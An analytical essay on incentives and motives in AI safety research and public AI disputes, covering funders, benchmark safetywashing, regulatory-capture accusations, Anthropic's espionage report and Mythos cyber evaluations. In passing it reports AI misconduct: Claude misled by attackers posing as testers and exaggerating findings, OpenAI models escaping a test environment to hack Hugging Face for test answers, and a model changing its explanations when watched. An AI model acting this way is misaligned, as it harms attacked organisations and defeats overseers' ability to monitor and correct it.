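Several of those donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also took part.

These donors' stake in Anthropic could lead them to favour research that helps the company, but worry about AI may explain both their investment and their funding of safety research. Comparing their grants from before and after 2021 would show whether their preferences changed once they had a stake. It would also help to know how often they fund groups that criticise Anthropic or campaign for rules it opposes, since such grants go against their financial interests.

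Even a donor with no shares can make mistakes, and they matter more when few other donors could correct them. Coefficient Giving became dominant partly for a respectable reason: effective altruists took AI risk seriously before most other funders did. A list of its grants cannot show whether it now overlooks good work. Finding out would require comparing the proposals it rejected with those it accepted, preferably using judges who do not depend on its money.

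Delaney and colleagues advise outside funders to support approaches that companies are unlikely to pursue, so that the field does not rely entirely on the same ideas. They make an exception for tests of dangerous abilities, which they think outsiders should fund even though companies already do much of this work, because companies have a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Outside testers whom the companies pay may also be lenient, as accountants sometimes are with the firms they audit.

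### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, accused most researchers in the field of choosing problems they can make progress on instead of the problems that will decide whether people survive advanced AI. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where the light is better, instead of in the park where he lost them.

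His main explanation is a selection effect. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but it is very hard to tell whether his work makes anyone safer.

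Wentworth applies the same idea to companies. A chief executive who wants to be the first to build human-level AI consults two safety experts. One believes that safety is extremely difficult and incompatible with a race, while the other's views leave some room for one. The executive adopts the second expert's views as company policy. Neither expert has changed his mind, and the executive may sincerely believe he chose on the merits.

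His other explanation is psychological. A third researcher, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that they would never see a problem. She has no idea where to start, flinches, and returns to something easier. She then justifies the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems. Wentworth says that if someone refutes this justification, a person who flinches will always find another.

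The story about Alice and Bob is incentive analysis, and Wentworth acknowledges that on this account the easy problems might be the right ones. The story about Carol is psychologizing, and it leaves her no way to defend herself, because any reason she gives for her research is treated as another symptom. Wentworth apologised for this, writing that he was being "very unfair" to the researchers concerned. He took it as given that most of the field was on the wrong track and asked people to argue about that elsewhere.

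Some readers responded by questioning Wentworth's own motives. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth praised, parodied the post by imagining a physicist called John who needs a postmortem to excuse his own programme's lack of empirical grounding. The parody describes Wentworth about as well as his story describes Carol. A later reviewer complained of "armchair psychologizing" but agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Another found the idea of flinching insightful.

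The most important objection is that choosing tractable problems can be sensible. If a hard problem is worth 100 times as much as an easy one, but a researcher is 200 times as likely to solve the easy one, she should work on the easy one. Wentworth would answer that the easy problems are worth almost nothing because solving them will not help align a superhuman AI. One commenter disputed this for debate and for Alice's problem, and said the theoretical objections do not rule out a solution that combines several imperfect methods. Examining Alice's and Bob's funding cannot settle this technical disagreement.

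Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared AI safety research with research on making AI more capable. For years, many academics looked down on building larger language models because it was not novel, and an important early paper on the benefits of scale went almost unnoticed. Capabilities research advanced even though its most popular work was often not the work that mattered. Gao thought interpretability might be similarly important. Wentworth largely agreed, and said interpretability researchers might plausibly solve the core problems if they had about ten times as much time as there seems to be. Since interpretability makes up almost a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, Wentworth's criticism covers less of the field than his title suggests.

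Other things could explain why few people work on the hardest theoretical problems. One commenter said that many researchers lost faith in the theoretical approach when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered it, more or less declared defeat. Another pointed out that theorists rarely get reliable signs that they are making progress. Training programmes also matter, because a newcomer with a few months to produce a poster will probably choose something she can finish, whether or not she is afraid of hard problems.

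Records from such programmes could show which explanation is best. If as many newcomers start on hard problems as on easy ones, but most of those on hard problems lose their funding within two years, that would support the story about Alice and Bob. If nearly everyone starts on easy problems, the cause lies earlier, in recruitment, training or the newcomers' own judgement. A donor could also offer five years of funding to a random half of the people who want to work on hard problems. If they did no better than the others, a lack of long-term funding would not have been the problem.

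### Credit and approval

Researchers also describe rewards that have little to do with money. Their accounts are testimony and sometimes conflict. One reader doubted that anyone flinches as Carol does, pointing out that people get credit for raising new difficulties, such as sensor tampering. Another replied that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends.

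People most often make claims about incentives when discussing interpretability. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it probably the "most broadly respected direction" in the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in a 2024 paper about free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

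Researchers also have ordinary reasons to work on interpretability. They can do it on small models that a university can afford, and it produces publishable results, as Delaney and colleagues note. It might even be the best way to find out whether a model is deceptive. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in this area, so a respected topic can fall out of favour. One could check whether researchers are following the evidence by looking at what happens after a method performs badly in a published test. If they are, they should lose interest at about the same rate whether or not they depend on the grantmakers Hendrycks mentioned.

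Credit for new ideas can also reward researchers for renaming old methods. Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. But a researcher who renames a method may not know the older work. Specialists could read such papers without the authors' names and mark which methods have precedents. If papers that rename a method attract more citations than equally good papers that acknowledge the original, the field is rewarding the new names, even if nobody chose them to gain credit.

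Some research communities deliberately give weight to established members' approval. To join the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment research, people have to gain significant trust from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. The forum's members may be keeping out bad work or people who disagree with them. They could check which by asking outside experts to judge a sample of writing from accepted and rejected applicants.

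### A small circle of colleagues and friends

Transformer argued that these habits make the field dangerously insular. Many safety researchers live in London or around San Francisco, where they may share offices, friends and partners with the people who fund them or build the models they study. METR, which tests AI systems, grew out of an organisation whose founder used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. According to the article, such a group may mistake its shared opinions for the truth and put too much effort into a few ideas.

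Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. The article criticises its funder's circle, so it is harder to explain by self-interest than a defence would be. However, it gives no example of a friendship or marriage that changed a research result, and it reports that interviewees generally thought colleagues handled these conflicts in good faith.

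Safety researchers have practical reasons for hiring people they know and for not publishing in the usual places. Alex Altair, who recently selected applicants for a research team, said it is much easier to hire someone he already knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that safety researchers outside universities told him they did not publish in the usual places because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

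Access to models is another reason to work in or near a company, though perhaps a weaker one than people think. Krueger said many researchers believe they must join a company to study the best models, but Transformer reports that some employees have little more access than academics do. If access explains why researchers cluster around companies, they should spread out when companies give outsiders the same access. If they don't, friendship, salaries and status become more plausible explanations.

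Insularity could do harm even if nobody intends it, because people who share assumptions may overlook the same mistakes. In a paper that Transformer quotes, a group of researchers worried that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers reporting that AI systems scheme, and that people who fear such behaviour may be too ready to see it. They also said most safety researchers are sincerely concerned. Outsiders could test this suspicion by reading the records of what the models did, without knowing who ran the experiment or what the experimenters concluded. If the outsiders saw scheming much less often than the experimenters did, the experimenters probably read too much into the records.

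### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Benchmarks, or standard tests, let researchers compare AI models and show their progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capabilities. If so, a company could train a larger model and announce its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done anything specifically to make it safer, a practice they call *safetywashing*.

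They examined 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score, choosing the combination that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

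| Benchmark | What the model should do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat people equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
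| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them as strongly may not be measuring anything different. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the benchmarks. The last two rows show the opposite problem, since more capable models flattered users more and knew more about biological weapons.

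They also showed that a reasonable measure of calibration can mostly track accuracy instead. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. In a simple version of the score, it gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Another always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a much better score because it is right more often. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

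Companies with the most capable models might also put the most work into safety, which could produce the same correlations. But the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7% among base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots, so differences in that training cannot explain most of the correlation.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. People may be safer with a model that believes fewer myths, even if it improved only because it is larger. Researchers can also test the same model before and after applying a safety method, so that any improvement comes from the method. Ren and colleagues accept this but say people tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, because a theory can be right about a danger even if nobody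 has yet built a good test for it.

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people label work as safety research because famous safety researchers did it, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want to appeal to funders who care about safety. The correlations between safety benchmarks and capability show that these people have an opportunity to mislead, but not how often they do so or whether they do it knowingly. The paper's clearest example is Google DeepMind, which reported part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind may have reported it for public relations or may simply have misread the benchmark.

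Some benchmarks may also have measured something separate from capability in older models and stopped doing so as models improved, in which case their creators did nothing wrong. One could test the claim about companies by counting how often the safety results they announce use benchmarks whose scores rise with capability. If companies choose these benchmarks more often than academics do, and even more often when governments are considering new rules, a wish to look responsible becomes a better explanation than habit. For grants, one could compare how researchers describe a project to a safety funder with how they describe it in the published paper.

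Hendrycks, who proposed the study, had a stake in its results because he had earlier helped to create two of the benchmarks it analysed, ETHICS, which did badly, and WMDP, which did well. Readers can check the results without deciding what he hoped to find, because the code is public and anyone can recalculate the correlations with newer models.

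## What have accusations of motive in public AI disputes established?

Public disputes about AI seldom come with code that anyone can rerun, and people often accuse each other of bad motives before an outsider has checked the disputed claim. Critics usually accuse AI companies of *regulatory capture*, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. They say the companies exaggerate AI's dangers so that governments will pass rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

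Evidence about whether the dangers are real does not settle whether the theory about motive is true, because a company can profit from an accurate warning and sincere people can warn of dangers that don't exist.

### Extinction and Big Tech, October 2023

In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning that AI might cause human extinction. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. With 22 others, they had just proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

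Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some of the risks to shut down competition. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture, as Tangermann reported in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. But he did not call them liars. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, he said that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about extinction but wrong, and that they felt superior enough to trust themselves, but not the public, with AI.

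Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. This is a good answer to the idea that Big Tech invented the risk, since he would not have needed to leave Google to lie for its benefit. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, who had accused three executives of exploiting the risk, because they could have been doing so while Hinton, with nothing to gain, sincerely warned about it.

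Nobody has since shown who was right about extinction. LeCun had offered a technical argument as well as an accusation. He told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, because otherwise Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Believers in instrumental convergence can reply that an AI system might seek power without any desire to dominate, because power helps with most goals.

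LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away, so rules against open models would have hurt it. He drew attention to this by boasting that at least one big company was releasing its models openly and not lying about the risk. Later evidence suggests that he cares about openness for more than commercial reasons, since he objected to a restriction that hurt a competitor when he could have kept quiet. By June 2026 he had left Meta and was running his own AI company, and he condemned the American government for blocking foreigners' use of Anthropic's most capable models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

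### The espionage report, November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI model Claude to try to break into the computers of roughly 30 organisations. A handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data.

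Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (quoted in The Stack). The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he also accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a similar strategy a month earlier. Amodei had rejected that charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

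Anthropic had not answered LeCun when IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* appeared, but it did answer some technical critics. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complains that Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that help other victims recognise the same attacker. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. But University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that defenders without the indicators could not tell whether the group had attacked them too.

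Klein also conceded that people had built the software that coordinated Claude's work, which he called the hardest part, and that they reviewed Claude's findings before it moved to the next step. He thought the same attacks would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

The figure of 80 to 90% therefore depends on what one counts. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the person does about 3 or 4% of the work (2 minutes out of 62, or 10 out of 250), less than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic attributes to people. Including the time it took to build the software would make the human share larger, perhaps much larger. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers outside researchers' doubts about the figure, and critics in BleepingComputer's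 *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) called the report "made up".

Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, was more careful. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks, but said outsiders did not know which tasks the AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. Her complaint did not depend on any claim about Anthropic's motives, and the company could have answered it by publishing more.

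In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The incident makes Anthropic's account more plausible in general, but it involved newer models and provides no evidence of who ran the 2025 campaign or how much of it Claude carried out.

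The report would also be an odd way to pursue regulatory capture. In it, Anthropic tells customers that spies tricked Claude by posing as security testers, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords and exaggerated what it had found. The misused model was closed, so the case shows that closed models are dangerous too. But Anthropic could detect the spies and ban their accounts, which it could not have done if they had been running an open model on their own computers. The report also recommends Claude for defending against such attacks. Anthropic could have published it whether the company was sincere or scheming. Supporting LeCun's charge would require evidence of what Anthropic asked legislators to do about open models, and whether it used this case to persuade them.

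### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Five months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous to release to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the company said the model had found critical faults in every widely used operating system and web browser, and that 99% of the faults it had found were still unpatched. Small (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* that Anthropic gave access to about 40 chosen companies.

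Several people called the warning marketing or something close to it, but not all of them dismissed the danger. In The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security start-up Corridor mocks Anthropic's "marketing schtick", with its cute cartoons about terrifying products, but says the threat from AI hackers is real. Sacks said the world had to take the threat seriously, and also that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Both were complaining about how Anthropic sold its warning, and they could have been right about that regardless of what Mythos could do.

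LeCun instead called the affair "BS from self-delusion". He was replying to a security company, Aisle, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis (Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*). If Anthropic had deluded itself, it was not running a cynical marketing campaign.

LeCun has explained his opponents' views in very different ways. In 2023 he said that some of them were genuinely worried. While still at Meta, he accused Amodei of intellectual dishonesty, according to The Decoder. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he says that people who expect language models to become superintelligent are "hypnotized", because the labs hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, and none can risk doing anything else. He may think different explanations fit different people, but his technical opinion that such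 models will not lead to human-level intelligence does not depend on any of these explanations. His remark about hiring is the easiest to test, since one could check whether engineers who move between labs hold more similar views than those who don't.

In this dispute, an outside body, the AI Security Institute, could test the technical claim. It had early access to Mythos and had been giving AI models the same kinds of hacking test since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's task was to measure what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

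The results are in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, and no model could do any of these before April 2025.

The institute also built a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

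Mythos failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never really reached the equipment. The institute also warned that its networks were easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and Mythos was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

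The developer Simon Willison read the results as support for Anthropic (Willison (2026)), while Scientific American thought they showed a real danger, but a narrower one than the company had implied. Both readings are reasonable, but the institute's published tests did not cover Anthropic's claim about every major operating system and browser, or Aisle's claim about cheaper models. To test Aisle's claim, someone would have to give the cheaper models the same code, without hints about where the faults are, and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

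A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all of the institute's attack simulations in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend. Anthropic's marketing cannot explain GPT-5.5's score, since a competitor built the model and a government institute tested it.

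These results make it hard to say that the warning was only marketing, but they don't show that marketing played no part. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning, that two months later the company added some guardrails and let anyone pay to use the model, and that the world had not ended. But a sincere company would also have released the model once it thought the guardrails were good enough, and its valuation might rise because investors believed a true claim about its product. Better evidence would be how many of the faults had been repaired before the release, and whether outside testers could get past the guardrails. If most of the faults were still open and the guardrails were weak, the company's talk of danger in April would look much less sincere.

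### Calls to slow down, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes his warning that AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Altman also said that the most advanced models were dangerous and that independent testers should examine them before release.

Critics suggested several motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, points to the coming American elections and the money both companies hoped to raise by going public. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute notes that cheaper open models were threatening the companies' business, though he also thinks many of their views are "very genuinely held". Trump called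 the talk of danger a hoax designed to help China, and Sacks thought the companies' proposals would let China win.

By then Sacks had been making his accusation for over a year. In August he called the proposed testing of models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. As Fortune (2026) summarises his theory, Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. On 1 December Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) presented him as ahead of his time because he had asked about the company's agenda in May 2025. But repeating an accusation for 18 months does not confirm it. In the same May 2025 remarks, Sacks said that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but complained that nothing supported the level of alarm. The article also quotes his worry that Anthropic is training a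 "Frankenstein" that may feel free to disobey its makers. So he and Amodei both fear losing control of AI, but disagree about how likely it is and what to do.

Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Scott Alexander, who had criticised O'Neil in 2017, gave a fuller reply in October. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the theories about hype, distraction and capture are all "clearly false". Its main evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies.

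Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In Field's smaller survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks overstated. If AI companies had invented the fear for profit, their staff would probably express it most.

The second point relies on dated records. Amodei discussed the risk in a long written debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. He proposed something similar in 2026. Elon Musk, who now runs an AI company and joined the calls for safety, described AI as humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he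 started OpenAI, that governments should regulate superhuman AI.

These records are strong evidence that the leaders did not make up their fears to sell shares in 2026, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture. In the same passage, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He may have been sincere, but a founder who believes this will probably count his own company among the good guys, and may then support rules that favour it. Alexander treats the leaders' sincerity as an answer to the whole theory, but it answers only the claim that they were lying.

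Critics can test the rest without knowing what Amodei really wants, by looking at what the companies ask for. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian article that relays reporting by Axios, says that Anthropic proposed a safety bill under which federal law would take precedence over state laws, an arrangement the company had earlier opposed. Anthropic said it would accept this only if the national standards were strict enough. A critic could compare drafts of the bill over time to see whether the company gave up strictness to get a single national rule. Sacks's prediction about queues is also testable in principle, because a bill can specify how long a test may take and whether small developers are exempt.

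It is too early to check Amodei's own forecast, as the period he named runs from March to September 2027.

### The same charge against sceptics

People who play down the risk face accusations about money too. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that AI systems trained by present methods would acquire alien goals and would kill everyone once they were more powerful than people.

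In the essay, Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the book relies on parables and gives almost no evidence from real AI systems. The book's online appendix lists six examples of bad behaviour, such as a chatbot that turned antisemitic and another that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they are hardly evidence of alien goals. They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly, so they expect training to control a model's motives much more closely. Finally, they think people can make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong.

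In an online discussion of the essay, one reader found the arguments reasonable but hard to read in good faith, because the writers' business depends on speeding up AI. Another replied that the same reasoning also applies to Yudkowsky, saying that his institute pays him $600,000 a year and that donors might stop giving if he announced that the risk was low. A third thought this sum modest for the AI industry and pointed out that Barnett could become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds.

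Barnett agreed that he stood to gain far more than Yudkowsky. But he said that he had been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and that writing essays was not a very profitable use of his time. Alexander offers the same kind of evidence for Amodei, and it deserves the same weight here. It makes it unlikely that Barnett formed his opinion because of the company. Another participant objected that people also deceive themselves, and will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about who they are. That may be so, but it applies to everyone who has taken a public position on AI, including Yudkowsky.

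The essay's case rests on public facts and arguments, so readers need not trust its writers. Some participants in the discussion did address its substance. One argued that certain dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so the lack of examples today is weak evidence of safety. Another said the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligence with selfish human motives could be just as deadly. This second objection applies to the essay's reassuring conclusion even if its reading of the six examples is right.

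Events since the essay appeared have not settled the matter. Platformer reported that OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. This resembles the cheating that Barnett and colleagues called one of the more plausible risks, and OpenAI found out in time to respond, as their argument about gradual repair would predict. But Tom's Hardware reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes recognised when it was being watched and altered its explanations to suit the study. If models behave differently under observation, developers will find it harder to notice and fix problems, which weakens the essay's argument regardless of who wrote it.

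One admirer of the essay regretted that the discussion had so far produced one comment on its substance and a great many about money. This is one participant's impression of one discussion, but it describes an effect that nobody has yet measured, in which talk about motives draws attention away from substance.

### Two accounts of the distraction claim

Critics of the AI companies often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is causing now. In the Associated Press story, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than the use of AI in weapons that already kill people.

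A writer who is worried about extinction argues in an online forum essay that it makes no sense, taken literally, to say that talk of extinction risk distracts from AI's present harms. Nobody says that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, although newspapers have limited space for both. The writer suggests that the dispute is really about status. If governments act on extinction risk, they imply that people like Yudkowsky were right all along and that critics like the AI researcher Timnit Gebru were wrong, and the public will then listen less to the critics about everything else. The writer offers this as a possibility and does not think that anyone reasons this way consciously.

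A commenter gave a simpler explanation, using the example of a police reformer who finds the newspapers full of stories about officers possessed by demons. The reformer would call these stories a distraction from corruption, because he doesn't believe in demons and wants to discuss a real problem. Someone who thinks that extinction by AI is a fantasy would feel the same way, without any thought of status. The writer replied that the reformer would be more diplomatic if he saw the demon-hunters as allies. The commenter answered that the reformer might have good reason to see them as opponents if he thought their ideas did more harm than good.

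The two explanations make different predictions. If critics object because of status, they should object less when someone they respect raises the same risk, while disbelief should lead them to object equally, whoever raises it. One could show critics the same warning attributed to different people and compare their reactions, but the forum essay does not report such a test. The essay advises arguing for work on extinction risk without presenting it as a replacement for work on present harms, and this advice does not depend on its theory.

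In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set motives aside and examined whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They turned this claim into an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

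For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They also cited evidence that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, and concluded that the claim is largely unsupported, although some distraction is possible.

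The paper's evidence has a gap, because attention to present harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without the talk of extinction. Suppose that articles about biased algorithms rose from 100 to 150 a year while AI became a much bigger subject. If they would have risen to 200 without that talk, the critics are right. Testing this would require a comparison, such as one between newspapers or parliaments that took up extinction risk at different times. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he has an interest in the conclusion. A reader who distrusts him can still check each step, because the paper states its premises and its evidence separately.

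Swoboda and colleagues show what the critics would have to prove. The forum essay may help to explain why the dispute is so bitter, but even if everything in it is true, it does not establish whether talk of extinction has taken anything away from work on present harms.

### Researchers who paid to speak

Some people have given up money or position to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, his refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

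Greed is a poor explanation for such statements against interest, though some people risked more than others by making them. Hinton was retiring from Google, so leaving may have been easier for him than for someone in mid-career. Kokotajlo and Coxon had more money at stake, and it would be unreasonable to say that they raised the alarm to protect the value of their shares. They may have hoped for admiration, but anyone who says so needs evidence about them in particular.

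Hinton's and Kokotajlo's sacrifices are evidence of how strongly they hold their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that it kills everyone. Both gave something up, but their estimates are too far apart for both to be correct.

The number of resignations can also be misleading. Suppose that 3,000 people work at AI companies, and that the most alarmed 1% resign whatever the real danger is. The public will hear from 30 sincere former employees whether or not AI is dangerous. Employees who looked at the same evidence and felt reassured have no reason to announce it. Resignations would be more informative if they became more frequent after particular internal test results, or if those who left could describe what they had seen in enough detail for others to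 check.

A sincere warning can also be useful to the people it criticises. Coxon wanted a pause in development. According to the Associated Press, the companies used his resignation to advertise their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders, shortly before they hoped to sell shares to the public. If that is right, his warning helped their business, but this is not evidence of why he gave it.

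Bengio has questioned his own motives, describing his psychological resistance to the idea that the technology he had spent his career on could be catastrophic. A researcher in his position might resist because accepting the danger would mean thinking worse of his life's work and disagreeing with old friends. These pressures discourage alarm, whereas critics of the field usually look for pressures that encourage it.

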